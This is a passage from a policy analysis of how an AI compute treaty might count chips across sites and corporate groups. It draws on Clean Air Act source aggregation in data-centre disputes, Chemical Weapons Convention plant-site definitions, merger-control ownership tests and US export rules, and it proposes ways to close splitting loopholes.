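This test is clearer than weighing degrees of dependence, and fairer to a company that can't make its neighbour install a filter. But it also makes splitting easier, because two firms can build what is in practice a single plant and have it count as two sources, as long as neither can give the other orders on pollution. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), a note from another law firm, says the agency's web page covers, among other things, how to ensure that emissions from nearby sites "are not counted together".

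### Caps that keep a source minor

A plant's status depends on its "potential to emit", the amount it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. The EPA had calculated this amount as though pollution controls didn't exist, until the court in *Alabama Power* made it take them into account. The current rule also counts limits on operating hours or fuel, provided the authorities can enforce them. Permit writers call a large plant that accepts such limits a "synthetic minor" source.

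The rule's text still requires a cap to be federally enforceable, but since court rulings in 1995 the EPA has also accepted caps that a state can enforce in practice. Under the EPA's 1989 guidance, an annual tonnage limit alone generally isn't enough, because an inspector who visits in May can't tell whether the plant will exceed it by December. The permit should also limit something an inspector can check, such as operating hours or fuel use.

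The calculated emissions of backup generators depend heavily on how many hours they are assumed to run. The EPA suggests a default of 500 hours a year for an emergency generator. One San Antonio data centre has 86 diesel generators and a permit to emit 99.8 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Opponents calculate that the generators would emit 2,017.5 tons if they ran for 876 hours, the most they think the Texas rule allows. At that rate, the generators would emit about 1,150 tons in the EPA's 500 hours, and each could run for about 43 hours a year within the permitted 99.8 tons.

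Caps would be riskier in a compute treaty. An air regulator can audit fuel receipts afterwards and fine a plant that ran too long, and the extra pollution is usually modest. But suppose a holder with 24 H100s promises to use no more than 15 at once. If it used 16, it could reach the monitored training level in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues in about a week, and an annual check might come 51 weeks after that. A hardware threshold should therefore count every chip installed, whatever the holder promises. A physical cap might deserve credit, for instance if inspectors had sealed the extra nine chips in a store room.

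### Adding related projects together

The three conditions group activities across space. Separate rules cover a plant that grows in stages, and they leave a gap. When a minor source expands, the expansion needs major review only if it would be a major source by itself. Where the threshold is 250 tons, a plant at 240 tons can therefore add another 240 without that review. The plant is then major, and much smaller additions can trigger major review. For these later additions, the regulator nets emissions increases against decreases over a window that opens five years before construction.

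To stop companies from splitting up one expansion, the EPA treats nominally separate changes as a single project if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. It adopted this interpretation in 2009, suspended it within months and reaffirmed it in 2018. Changes made three or more years apart are presumed unrelated, but either side can rebut that presumption.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is building for OpenAI, is an example of staged permitting. In 2024 the developers obtained minor permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. In 2025 they applied for a major permit to add more turbines, and they now want 41 more, plus 18 generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that everything should have gone into one permit. In its handbooks, the EPA calls minor permits that precede major ones in this way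 "sham permits". Crusoe says it will use the existing turbines only for backup.

The expansion will go through full review, but the first ten turbines are already standing beside the neighbours' homes. Under a compute treaty, a company could similarly install 15 H100s, then another 15, and argue that each batch was below the threshold of 16. A treaty can avoid this problem by applying the threshold to the total after each addition.

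### Two disputes over data centres

A dispute in San Antonio involves all of these questions. Vantage, a data-centre company, is building two campuses there, each with a gas-fired power plant built by its partner VoltaGrid. The two plants total 423 megawatts. Vantage and VoltaGrid hold separate minor permits at each campus. Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026) argued in a formal notice in July that each campus is a single major source. Environmental groups filed suit on 21 September, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). Vantage told Texas Public Radio that it takes its environmental responsibilities seriously (*Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers*, 2026).

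The figures for nitrogen oxides at the larger campus, on Omicron Drive, are:

| | Permit limit (tons a year) | Opponents' estimate of capacity (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage's 86 diesel generators | 99.8 | 2,017.5 |
| VoltaGrid's 80 gas engines | 49.97 | 1,429.63 |
| Both together | 149.77 | 3,447.13 |

The threshold in San Antonio fell from 100 tons to 50 in July 2024. Vantage got its first permit before the change and VoltaGrid got its permit afterwards, so each limit sits just under the figure that applied when that company first obtained a permit. (Vantage started with 22 generators and added 64 in May 2025. The opponents expect the companies to argue that the date when construction began fixes the threshold.)

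Together, the two permits allow about three times the current threshold for nitrogen oxides, so the single-source question could decide the case for that pollutant. It matters less for carbon monoxide, because the permitted amounts total 237.76 tons against a threshold of 250, and the opponents must also show that the permit limits don't really restrict emissions. They make that argument for every pollutant, saying that these are minor sources "on paper only" because the permits contain no adequate operating limits or monitoring. If a court agrees, each half of the campus is a major source by itself and the grouping no longer matters.

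If the outcome does depend on grouping, the properties are plainly adjacent. Power generation and data processing have different industrial codes, but the opponents argue that the plants serve only the campuses and so count as support facilities. The environmental law group Earthjustice makes the same argument about a similar project in a 2026 letter to the EPA. Common control looks like the hardest condition to prove. Vantage and VoltaGrid describe themselves as partners, but under the Meadowbrook approach the opponents probably need to show that one company can dictate decisions about the other's emissions. Whether it can may depend on a private contract. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), a note for corporate clients, calls the question novel.

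VoltaGrid's Omicron Drive permit allows 24.29 tons of volatile organic compounds and 31.54 tons of formaldehyde. Formaldehyde is itself a volatile organic compound, but the first figure is too small to include it. Together they total 55.83 tons, which is over the 50-ton threshold even without grouping any sites. What a rule counts can matter as much as which sites it groups, as MIRI found when it had to add memory to its definition of a chip cluster.

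The other dispute is about the word "stationary". Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026) reports that the civil rights organisation sued Elon Musk's xAI in April over 27 gas turbines that the company had installed without air permits to power a data centre near Memphis. The defendants argue that the turbines are mobile and need no such permit, because they sit on trailers and will stay for less than 12 months. Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) warns that if this argument succeeds, it could exempt many similar power plants from permits. Servers fit in shipping containers and are easier to move than turbines. A compute rule that covered only fixed buildings would invite the same defence, so the rule should count chips wherever they are, including those on lorries.

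### Rewriting the test for chips

A compute treaty that copied the three conditions unchanged would make splitting easy, because a holder could avoid grouping by ensuring that its sites fail just one. Each condition needs its own replacement, and the treaty may need to group sites that meet any one of the new conditions instead of requiring all of them.

The test's industrial grouping code keeps unrelated activities, such as a bakery and the garage next door, from being counted as one source. For compute, the obvious substitute is the type of chip, counting AI chips but not ordinary office processors. Grouping by declared use would be a mistake because the same H100 can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. An operator could therefore label half a hall "training" and half "customer service" and claim two sites. By contrast, an inspector can check the type of chip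 by looking in the rack.

An adjacency test based on a fixed distance is easy to apply but weak when used alone. Suppose a treaty counted any sites within a quarter of a mile of each other as one. A developer could split 100,000 H100s into 6,250 sites of 16 and, packing them as tightly as the rule allowed, fit them into about 340 square miles, not much more than the land area of New York City. The rule would stop people from splitting a cluster across one street or campus, which is worth doing, but it wouldn't stop a determined developer.

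A network link comes closer than physical proximity to the concern behind a compute treaty. Treaty drafters could still use a functional test after *Summit*, because the court rejected one only on the ground that the regulation said "adjacent", and drafters can choose a different word. The stronger objection, which the EPA raised in 1980, is that functional tests require a detailed inquiry into every case.

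A connection test therefore works better alongside a distance test than in place of one. The oil and gas rule groups sites only if they are close together and share equipment, which makes sense for a regulator trying not to cover too many wells. Scher and colleagues' draft accepts either proximity or a connection, which suits computing better, but its co-location test needs a distance and a measuring point. Measuring from the centre of the equipment works for a wellhead, but the centres of two data halls can be 500 metres apart while their walls nearly touch, so measuring between the nearest chips would be safer.

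**Control.** Often one firm owns the building, another owns the chips and a third rents them. The EPA's 2018 approach is useful here if it is applied to decisions that affect the compute threshold instead of air rules. Those decisions are how many chips to install, how to connect them and what to run on them. A landlord that supplies only space and electricity usually makes none of these decisions, though it can refuse a tenant more electricity. The chip owner makes the first two, and the firm renting the chips often makes the third.

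In the building where ten tenants have two H100s each, the EPA's approach would give ten small holders if the tenants run unrelated businesses. If one AI developer rents all 20 chips for a single job, that developer controls their use, and a rule based on control should attribute all 20 to it. A rule based on ownership would miss this. (Merger and sanctions law have their own, more elaborate tests for control of one company by another.) But rental contracts can change overnight, while the chips stay where they are. This is a good reason to count co-located chips together whoever controls them, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, and to use the control test for chips that are far apart.

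### Pollution is local and computation is not

The Clean Air Act groups nearby sites because much of the harm from air pollution falls on people near the source. Two plants 300 miles apart do little harm to each other's neighbours, so a regulator loses little by treating them as separate. The main reason for the adjacency condition does not apply to AI training, because two data centres 300 miles apart can train one model with the same result as if they shared a building, apart from the added time and cost.

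Enforcement also relies on neighbours. Residents in Abilene saw dust clouds and exhaust stacks, and private groups went to court in both data-centre disputes under a law that lets citizens sue. Such suits are uncertain because the federal government can intervene. WilmerHale reports that the government recently moved to have one dismissed as a threat to national and energy security. Neighbours would have little reason to suspect a room with 15 H100s, since it has no smokestack.

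Distance is still useful in practice, because an inspector checking one hall can walk to the next and count its chips during the same visit.

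## Grouping plants on one site: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms-control negotiators had to decide what counts as one site long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. Many chemicals that can go into a weapon also have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, therefore lets companies make such chemicals but requires each member state to declare the sites that make them in large quantities. States send the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of the sites.

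The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their closest precursors, and has separate, much stricter rules. Schedule 2 covers other dangerous chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment might be able to make listed ones.

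### Units, plants and plant sites

Part I of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three sizes of facility, each inside the next:

- A **unit** is the combination of equipment, including vessels, that it takes to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A **plant** is "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" that contains one or more units and supporting areas such as storage or a control laboratory.
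- A **plant site** is "the local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control. It includes what the plants share, such as offices, utilities, waste treatment and a warehouse.

The definitions contain no distances. The word "local" presumably rules out treating plants in two cities as one site, but it leaves unclear whether two plants separated by a public road count as one site.

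The distinction between a plant and a unit is also unclear. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for governments, confusing the two is one of the most common problems in declarations of unlisted organic chemicals. The handbook generally treats a building with several sets of equipment as one plant with several units, though several integrated buildings can also form one plant. Two reactors will therefore usually count together if they are in the same building, but may not if they are in separate ones.

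A company could use the phrase "one operational control" to divide a site on paper. If it hires a contractor to run one of its plants, that plant may no longer belong to the same site. The OPCW's forms allow a plant and its site to have different operators, but the state should then explain why it hasn't declared the plant as part of a separate site. The presumption is therefore that a plant with a different operator belongs to a separate site, which helps anyone who wants to split a site.

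### Where each threshold applies

The treaty text sets most of its thresholds at the level of the plant:

| Chemicals | Declaration threshold (a year) | Level in the treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, marked with an asterisk (the incapacitating agent BZ) | More than 1 kg | Plant |
| Schedule 2, rest of Part A | More than 100 kg | Plant |
| Schedule 2, Part B | More than 1 tonne | Plant |
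| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes | Plant |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical | Plant |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | More than 200 tonnes | Plant site |

Producing, processing or consuming a Schedule 2 chemical can trigger a declaration, and a plant counts if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to in the next year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, whether in the previous year or expected in the next.

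Each plant threshold applies to one chemical at a time, so a plant that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene and 25 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide has nothing to declare, even though it has made 50 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Only the 200-tonne threshold applies to the combined total of different chemicals. A compute treaty that converts all chips to H100-equivalents avoids this gap, but separate limits for each chip model would encourage holders to mix models.

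Even the site-wide sum depends on where one plant ends and the next begins. Suppose a site makes 120 tonnes of an unlisted organic chemical and turns it into 110 tonnes of another. If both steps happen in one plant, only the final 110 tonnes count and the site is exempt. If a second plant carries out the second step, both quantities count, and the site must declare the total of 230 tonnes.

Inspections start at higher quantities than declarations. For Schedule 2 chemicals in Part A, the inspection thresholds are 10 kg for BZ and 1 tonne for the rest, ten times the declaration thresholds. For Schedule 3, Part VIII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows inspections of declared sites that make more than 200 tonnes in aggregate. The OPCW selects these sites at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each one. It must give at least five days' notice, and a visit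 lasts no more than 24 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

### Two plants making 20 tonnes each

Suppose a site has two plants, each making 20 tonnes of phosgene a year, for a total of 40. Part VIII requires states to declare "all plant sites that comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. Read literally, this exempts the site because neither plant makes more than 30 tonnes. A site-wide threshold of 30 tonnes would cover it.

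The rules on unlisted organic chemicals in Part IX count against the other possible reading of the phrase, that the plants *together* produced more than 30 tonnes. Those rules cover sites that "produced" more than 200 tonnes and, separately, sites that "comprise one or more plants" making more than 30 tonnes of a chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Part IX then defines such a plant as one that exceeds 30 tonnes on its own. The drafters evidently knew how to write a site-wide total, but for Schedule 3 they used the "one or more plants" wording.

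The United Kingdom adds up production across the whole site, even though the treaty's literal wording applies the threshold to each plant. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), three plants making 20, 5 and 15 tonnes need a declaration because the site total is 40, while three making 10, 5 and 6 tonnes don't because the total is 21. A phosgene site with two 20-tonne plants must therefore be declared in Britain but could go undeclared in a country that follows the literal wording. The British rule doesn't breach the treaty, since a state may require more of its companies than the treaty does. But a site's absence from the OPCW's list may mean different things in different countries.

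Under the literal reading, the gap also affects inspections. The 200-tonne inspection threshold applies to a site's total production, but only if the state has declared the site. Eight plants making 29 tonnes each would produce 232 tonnes on one site, yet the site would not be on the list from which the OPCW chooses where to inspect. A compute treaty would have the same fault if it set its declaration threshold per hall and its inspection threshold per campus.

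Part VIII contains no clause against dividing production to get this result. (Another member could still demand a challenge inspection, a special visit to a site it suspects.)

### How a British company decides what to add up

The British government serves companies with a notice under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Failing to reply on time without a reasonable excuse is an offence, as is knowingly giving false information. For the yearly forecast of Schedule 3 production, a company works through these steps:

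1. It takes one site at a time, because each declaration covers a single site.
2. It checks whether the site will make a Schedule 3 chemical and, if the chemical is in a mixture, whether its concentration will exceed 30 percent at any point in the process.
3. It adds up the expected production of that chemical in every plant on the site.
4. If the total is above 30 tonnes, it declares the site, with a separate record for each plant that makes the chemical and a combined figure for the site.
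5. If the total is above 200 tonnes, it says so on the form, because the OPCW may then inspect.

The company never has to add together what it produces at different sites. If it makes 20 tonnes in Hull and 20 in Bristol, it doesn't reach the threshold at either site.

If plans change during the year, the treaty requires states to declare additional activity at least five days before it begins. Britain requires companies to report it at least ten days before, so officials have five days between the two deadlines to check the figures and pass them on.

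A site can also fall below the threshold. Britain requires a site that expects no declarable production to say so. According to the OPCW, several other states send nothing, so it can't tell whether production has dropped or the state has forgotten the site. For unlisted organic chemicals, the OPCW assumes that a site without an update is still operating as before. Inspectors therefore used to visit sites that no longer needed inspection, until most states followed a 2008 recommendation to replace their whole list of sites every year.

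This matters more for splitting, because a company that broke up a declared chip cluster could drop off the register without anyone knowing whether it had sold the chips or moved them next door. A compute treaty should therefore require a closing report that gives the new location of every chip. The follow-up reports in the 2024 US proposal would not include this.

### National totals and trade figures

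Besides declaring sites, each member state sends the OPCW "aggregate national data" every year, which are national totals for each chemical. The totals cover production, imports and exports for Schedule 3 chemicals, plus processing and consumption for Schedule 2 chemicals. The state breaks down its trade by partner country but gives no figures for individual companies or shipments.

In 2002 the members agreed on guidelines that apply the plant thresholds to each country's total. A country whose laboratories together consume 1.5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 Part B chemical must report it, even if none of them uses more than 100 kg. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the guidelines cover only imports and exports. The OPCW's handbook applies the same 30-tonne threshold to national production, but notes that members haven't agreed on guidelines for it.

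The 40 tonnes of phosgene from the two-plant site should therefore appear in the national total even if nobody declares the site. But the guidelines cover only how states report their data, and each state decides how to collect them. A government that surveys only plants that make more than 30 tonnes won't find out about these 40 tonnes.

Even an accurate total wouldn't reveal where the phosgene came from. In principle, the OPCW could subtract the output of declared sites from the national figure and see what was left. But Schedule 3 sites report their production in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If a country reports 640 tonnes and has one declared site in that range, the site might account for all 640 tonnes or only 600. Declarations with exact chip counts would make this subtraction much more useful. (Nuclear safeguards take state-wide totals further.)

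The OPCW also compares trade figures, since the exporting and importing governments both report the same shipment. It flags a mismatch when their figures differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold. In one of its made-up examples, a country reports exporting 20 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and its partner reports importing 100 tonnes. The OPCW writes to both governments, which are expected to check their own records, compare them with customs data, go back to the companies and then consult each other. The letters include a reference key for each mismatch, so that officials can discuss it without disclosing classified figures.

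If the governments can't explain the difference, they tell the OPCW, and the handbook sets out no further sanction. Members have agreed to send a first response to most other OPCW queries within 90 days, but that deadline doesn't cover trade mismatches.

The OPCW describes these mismatches as a major and long-standing problem. Many have innocent causes:

- A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries report it in different years.
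- A trader and its customer both declare the same import.
- Somebody enters 15,000 kilograms as 15,000 tonnes, or uses Swaziland's country code for Switzerland.
- One country counts dilute mixtures that the other leaves out.

Until 2008 the members had no common understanding of "import" and "export". Voluntary guidelines now define both as physical movement from the country of dispatch to the intended destination, excluding countries the goods only pass through.

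Ordinary errors are so common that a mismatch in chemical trade records is weak evidence of cheating. Chip records should be easier to reconcile, because many chips have serial numbers, unlike batches of phosgene. Two governments could match individual shipments instead of yearly totals, which would remove the problem with December shipments and most of the double counting. If a chip appeared in the exporter's records but never in the importer's register, inspectors could ask about that specific chip.

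### Dilution and captive use

The treaty's authors left open some questions about which production counts towards the thresholds, and the members took years to answer them.

The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a "low concentration" of a listed chemical but leaves the percentage to later guidelines. In 2000 the members set the limit at 30 percent for Schedule 3 and for Part B of Schedule 2. They didn't agree on a limit for Part A of Schedule 2 until December 2009, more than 12 years after the treaty took effect. Mixtures containing 1 percent or less of a Part A chemical are now exempt, as are those containing up to 10 percent if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold. Some states still use other limits when they report trade.

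The exemption can cover large quantities. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a mixture with 30 percent triethanolamine does not have to declare any of the 300 tonnes of the chemical it has made, while a plant that makes 100 tonnes of a 40 percent mixture must declare, even though it has made only 40 tonnes.

Purification raised a related problem. A company might make a chemical at 20 percent strength and then concentrate it to 90 percent. The treaty defines production as a chemical reaction and treats purification as processing, so the company could argue that it had never produced anything above the limit. In 2003 the members decided that production includes any purification within the same plant. Purification in a separate plant still counts as processing, which doesn't trigger a Schedule 3 declaration, so a company could apparently still avoid that declaration by putting the two steps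 in separate plants.

The treaty's members also had to decide how to treat chemicals in "captive use", which a process makes and consumes straight away without anyone taking them out of the pipes. They recognised that members could apply the treaty unevenly to these chemicals. In 2004 they decided that such a chemical counts if it is stable enough for the company to isolate, even if the company normally doesn't. A 2003 decision had already excluded intermediates that exist too briefly for anyone to isolate, even by dismantling the plant. Companies often don't measure chemicals in captive use, so they may calculate the amount.

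Both decisions have parallels in computing. A compute treaty has to define which chips count, just as the convention's members had to decide which mixtures count. If the treaty exempts every chip below a certain speed, an owner can build a large cluster from slower chips, much as a chemical company can hold 300 tonnes of a chemical in dilute form.

The captive-use decision depends on what a company could do with its equipment, regardless of what it normally does. The same approach would count two groups of servers as one cluster if cables and switches already connected them, even if the operator kept the link turned off. This test is narrower than counting all chips capable of joint work, and an inspector could apply it by looking at the cabling.

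### Racks, halls and campuses

A data-centre campus has layers similar to those of a chemical works. A rack of servers corresponds to a unit, a hall to a plant, and the campus, with its shared power and cooling, to a plant site. An AI compute treaty has to specify which layer its threshold applies to.

Racks are a poor unit for the threshold because operators can rearrange them in an afternoon. Halls are more permanent, but a threshold for each hall would have the same problem as in the phosgene example. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a campus with five halls of 15 H100s each would have 75 and declare none. With a limit of about 1,000, the licensing level in *Keep the Future Human*, a campus with ten halls of 900 each would have 9,000 and need no licence. An operator could also divide a hall with a partition and count it as two.

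The campus is therefore the best of the three levels at which to apply the threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no boundary for "co-located" chips, and the campus would supply one. Once a campus passes the threshold, the operator should report each hall separately, as British chemical companies do for each plant, so that inspectors know where to go.

This still requires a definition of a campus, and the chemical treaty's definition would need changing. Its condition of "one operational control" would let an owner lease each hall to a different company and claim ten campuses. A better rule would treat halls in the same locality as one campus if they share major infrastructure, such as an electrical substation, a cooling plant or a private fibre network, regardless of who runs them. This would be harder to evade because a second substation is expensive and easy to see, while leases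 are cheap to rewrite. An operator who disputed the grouping would have to show that the halls were independent.

A campus total wouldn't catch a holder who spreads chips across many cities, and registering those small sites would make inspection harder. The Convention limits routine inspections of a state's Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites to three a year plus 5 percent of the sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20, which a state reaches at 340 sites. If a compute treaty copied this formula and a holder declared 100,000 H100s in 6,250 sites of 16, inspectors would need more than 300 years to visit each site once. A compute treaty should tie the number of inspections to the number of chips a state has declared, so that spreading chips out doesn't reduce the share that inspectors see.

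## Grouping companies: merger control, sanctions and export rules

A rule can catch a company that keeps 15 H100s in each of ten cities only if it adds up all the chips the company owns. The company can then put each batch into a separate subsidiary. Other fields of law faced this problem long ago. Competition authorities need to know how large a buyer is to decide whether a merger matters, and sanctions achieve little if a blacklisted company can trade through a new subsidiary.

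### The ultimate parent in US merger law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US government before large mergers. The duty falls on a "person", which Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules define as an ultimate parent and everything it controls, directly or indirectly. An ultimate parent is an entity that no other entity controls. It can be a human being, so someone who controls two otherwise unrelated companies forms a single "person" with both.

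An entity controls a company if it meets either of two tests:

- It holds 50 percent or more of the voting shares.
- It has a contractual power to appoint 50 percent or more of the directors.

Partnerships have no voting shares, so the test for them is a right to half of the profits, or to half of the assets if the partnership dissolves.

When an investor controls a company, the rules count all of that company's holdings as the investor's, even if the investor has only a partial stake in it. In one of the FTC's examples, an investor has a right to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each of those has a right to a third of the profits of a new one. The investor will receive only a third of the new partnership's profits. But because it controls the first two partnerships, the rules attribute their combined two-thirds to it, and the new partnership joins its group.

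In an email published by the FTC (2024), agency staff explained that a buyer who gains control of a company must include 100 percent of that company's assets when it calculates its own size. A compute rule should likewise count all of a subsidiary's chips, because a parent that owns 60 percent of the subsidiary can direct all of them.

If two companies each own half of another company, both are its ultimate parents and it belongs to both groups. This double counting is harmless for a declaration threshold, but anyone calculating a national total would have to remove the duplicates.

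The board test matters because some AI companies have unusual structures. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the operating company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, but the foundation had the right to appoint the board. The foundation would therefore be the parent under the board test, although no shareholder would qualify under a test of majority ownership.

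Careful drafting can also defeat the board test. A letter to FTC staff describes a company with five directors, where two shareholders each appoint two and must agree on the fifth. Neither controls the company, because neither can appoint half the board alone. Two AI developers could share a data-centre company on these terms, and neither would have to add the company's chips to its own total. FTC staff have been stricter when one person holds several partial rights. The FTC (1999) agreed that a man with a third of the votes and the power to appoint one of three directors had control, although neither right amounted to half.

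The rules define holding as beneficial ownership, so shares that a stockbroker keeps for a client count as the client's. The rules are weaker on trusts, because an irrevocable trust generally holds its own assets and the trustee doesn't add them to the trustee's own holdings. A compute rule that copied this approach would also need to attribute a trust's chips to whoever directs their use.

### Earlier holdings and a new purchase

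A buyer might try to escape notification by buying a company's shares in instalments. Section 801.13 of the rules, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, counts all the shares the buyer will hold after the purchase. If the threshold were $100 million, a buyer who held shares worth $70 million and bought another $40 million would have to notify, because the total would be $110 million.

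A hardware threshold needs the same running total, however long a company waits between orders.

The merger rule has limits that a compute rule shouldn't copy. According to the FTC's overview, buyers add up acquisitions from the same "acquired person", meaning the same corporate group on the selling side. That works for measuring how much of one target a buyer has absorbed, but if a developer buys 15 chips from each of ten dealers, a compute rule should count all 150. The overview also describes different rules for shares, assets and stakes in partnerships, so the result can depend on the legal form of the purchase.

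US merger reporting rules once had a large gap for partnerships. According to a notice on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, FTC staff long treated a stake in a partnership as neither shares nor assets. Buyers had to report only if they acquired the whole partnership, so they could take 99 percent without notifying anyone. The FTC later extended the rules to controlling stakes. A compute treaty can avoid this gap by covering every kind of legal entity from the start.

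### "Decisive influence" in the EU

The EU Merger Regulation sets no minimum shareholding for control. Under Article 3, a company controls another if rights, contracts or any other means allow it to exercise "decisive influence" over the other. According to Competition Policy International, a minority shareholder can have control if its shares carry the right to appoint more than half of the board, and vetoes can confer control too. A 35 percent shareholder may also have control if the other shares are so widely scattered that 35 percent usually wins the vote.

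In the five-director company, the EU would therefore check whether each shareholder could block the budget or the business plan, which the US rules do not require. If each could, the two would have joint control, whatever the arrangement for the fifth director.

EU law uses a more mechanical test to measure how large the merging companies are. Article 5(4) adds to a company's turnover that of every business in which it has one of the following:

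- more than half of the capital or business assets
- more than half of the votes
- the power to appoint more than half of the board
- the right to manage the business's affairs

It then adds the company's parents and their other subsidiaries. A separate provision combines staged deals between the same parties within two years. Officials can work with a vague test when they are examining one deal with the contracts in front of them. A company that has to work out its own total, perhaps every quarter, needs criteria it can apply without a ruling. Declaring compute is much closer to the company's task than to the officials'.

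"More than half" differs from the American "50 percent or more", which matters for joint ventures. The European Commission generally divides the turnover of a jointly controlled company equally among its parents. Suppose the declaration threshold is 16 H100s, and two developers have eight each and each own half of a company that has 14. Under the American method, each developer counts 22 and must declare. Under the European method, each counts 15 and is exempt. Dividing makes sense for turnover, because each euro of sales should be counted once, but it makes less sense for chips, because either partner might use all 14 for a week.

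### Companies that a government owns

Under US merger rules, a foreign state isn't an "entity", so two corporations controlled by the same state count as separate persons, and each is its own ultimate parent. If a compute treaty copied the FTC's definition, a government could set up a thousand state companies with 15 H100s each, and none would have to declare its chips.

Under a recital to the EU Merger Regulation, officials should group state-owned companies that form "an economic unit with an independent power of decision", regardless of who holds the capital. Two state railways can therefore count as separate companies if each has its own board and strategy, but they count as one if they take instructions from the same ministry.

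In 2016, the European Commission reviewed a deal in which China General Nuclear joined the French power company EDF in a British nuclear project. It concluded that the Chinese company wasn't independent of the central agency that supervises China's state-owned firms. It therefore added the turnover of other Chinese state-owned energy companies, which brought the deal within EU jurisdiction.

American foreign-investment screening also combines the holdings of a foreign state's national and subnational governments. The text on the eCFR sets the threshold at a combined interest of 49 percent or more. For indirect stakes, it counts a parent's interest in its subsidiary as 100 percent.

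A compute treaty could presume that all companies owned by a state are one group, and let a company rebut this with evidence that it makes its own decisions about chips. An outside body would have to judge that evidence, because the government benefits when more of its companies are counted as independent. The presumption also only helps if someone knows which companies the state owns.

### Adding up the stakes of several owners

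Sanctions lawyers use a simpler test. When the US Treasury blacklists a person or company, any business in which that party owns at least 50 percent is generally blacklisted too, even if the Treasury hasn't named it. The test adds together the stakes of all blacklisted owners, so if three of them own 20 percent each, American companies can't deal with the business. Only ownership counts, so a blacklisted manager who runs a company without owning it doesn't trigger the rule.

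The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, long covered a listed company and its branches but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. According to the Federal Register (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was concerned that listed companies could create new foreign firms to get around the list, and it often had to issue more rules to add such firms by name.

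BIS adopted the Treasury's approach in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest apply. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out, apply for a licence or use an exception.

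The rule was in effect for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the United States and China. So in December 2026, a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company is again outside the Entity List unless BIS names it. BIS intends to consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the rule could return in a different form.

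Six weeks was too short to learn how well the rule worked. Its suspension shows that an ownership test one country applies to another's companies can be given up as a concession in negotiations. A treaty would apply the same test to all parties, which might make it last longer, but they would first have to agree on it.

### Headquarters and the chip rules

Advanced AI chips come under another test that doesn't depend on a list of names. The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule on data centres has applied to direct shipments of chips since November 2023, so exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it is. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it wouldn't enforce a broader chip rule from the Biden administration, and some exporters wondered whether the licence requirement still applied. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed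 that it did, and the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes it as still in force in November.

The two tests can give different results for the same company. If a listed Chinese company wholly owns a Singapore firm, the parent's listing doesn't restrict the sale of an ordinary machine tool to that firm while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. But selling the firm an advanced AI chip requires a licence because its parent is headquartered in China.

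The parent's location can also exempt a company. The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

A test based on who receives the chips didn't cover customers who rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network wasn't an export. A Chinese group that couldn't buy H100s for its Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

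The November rule narrows the gap and contains something close to an aggregation rule for compute. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement applies when a data centre gives such customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 758 H100s. The total is counted across one data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So a cloud company can't stay under the limit by serving a Chinese customer from two linked buildings with 400 H100s each.

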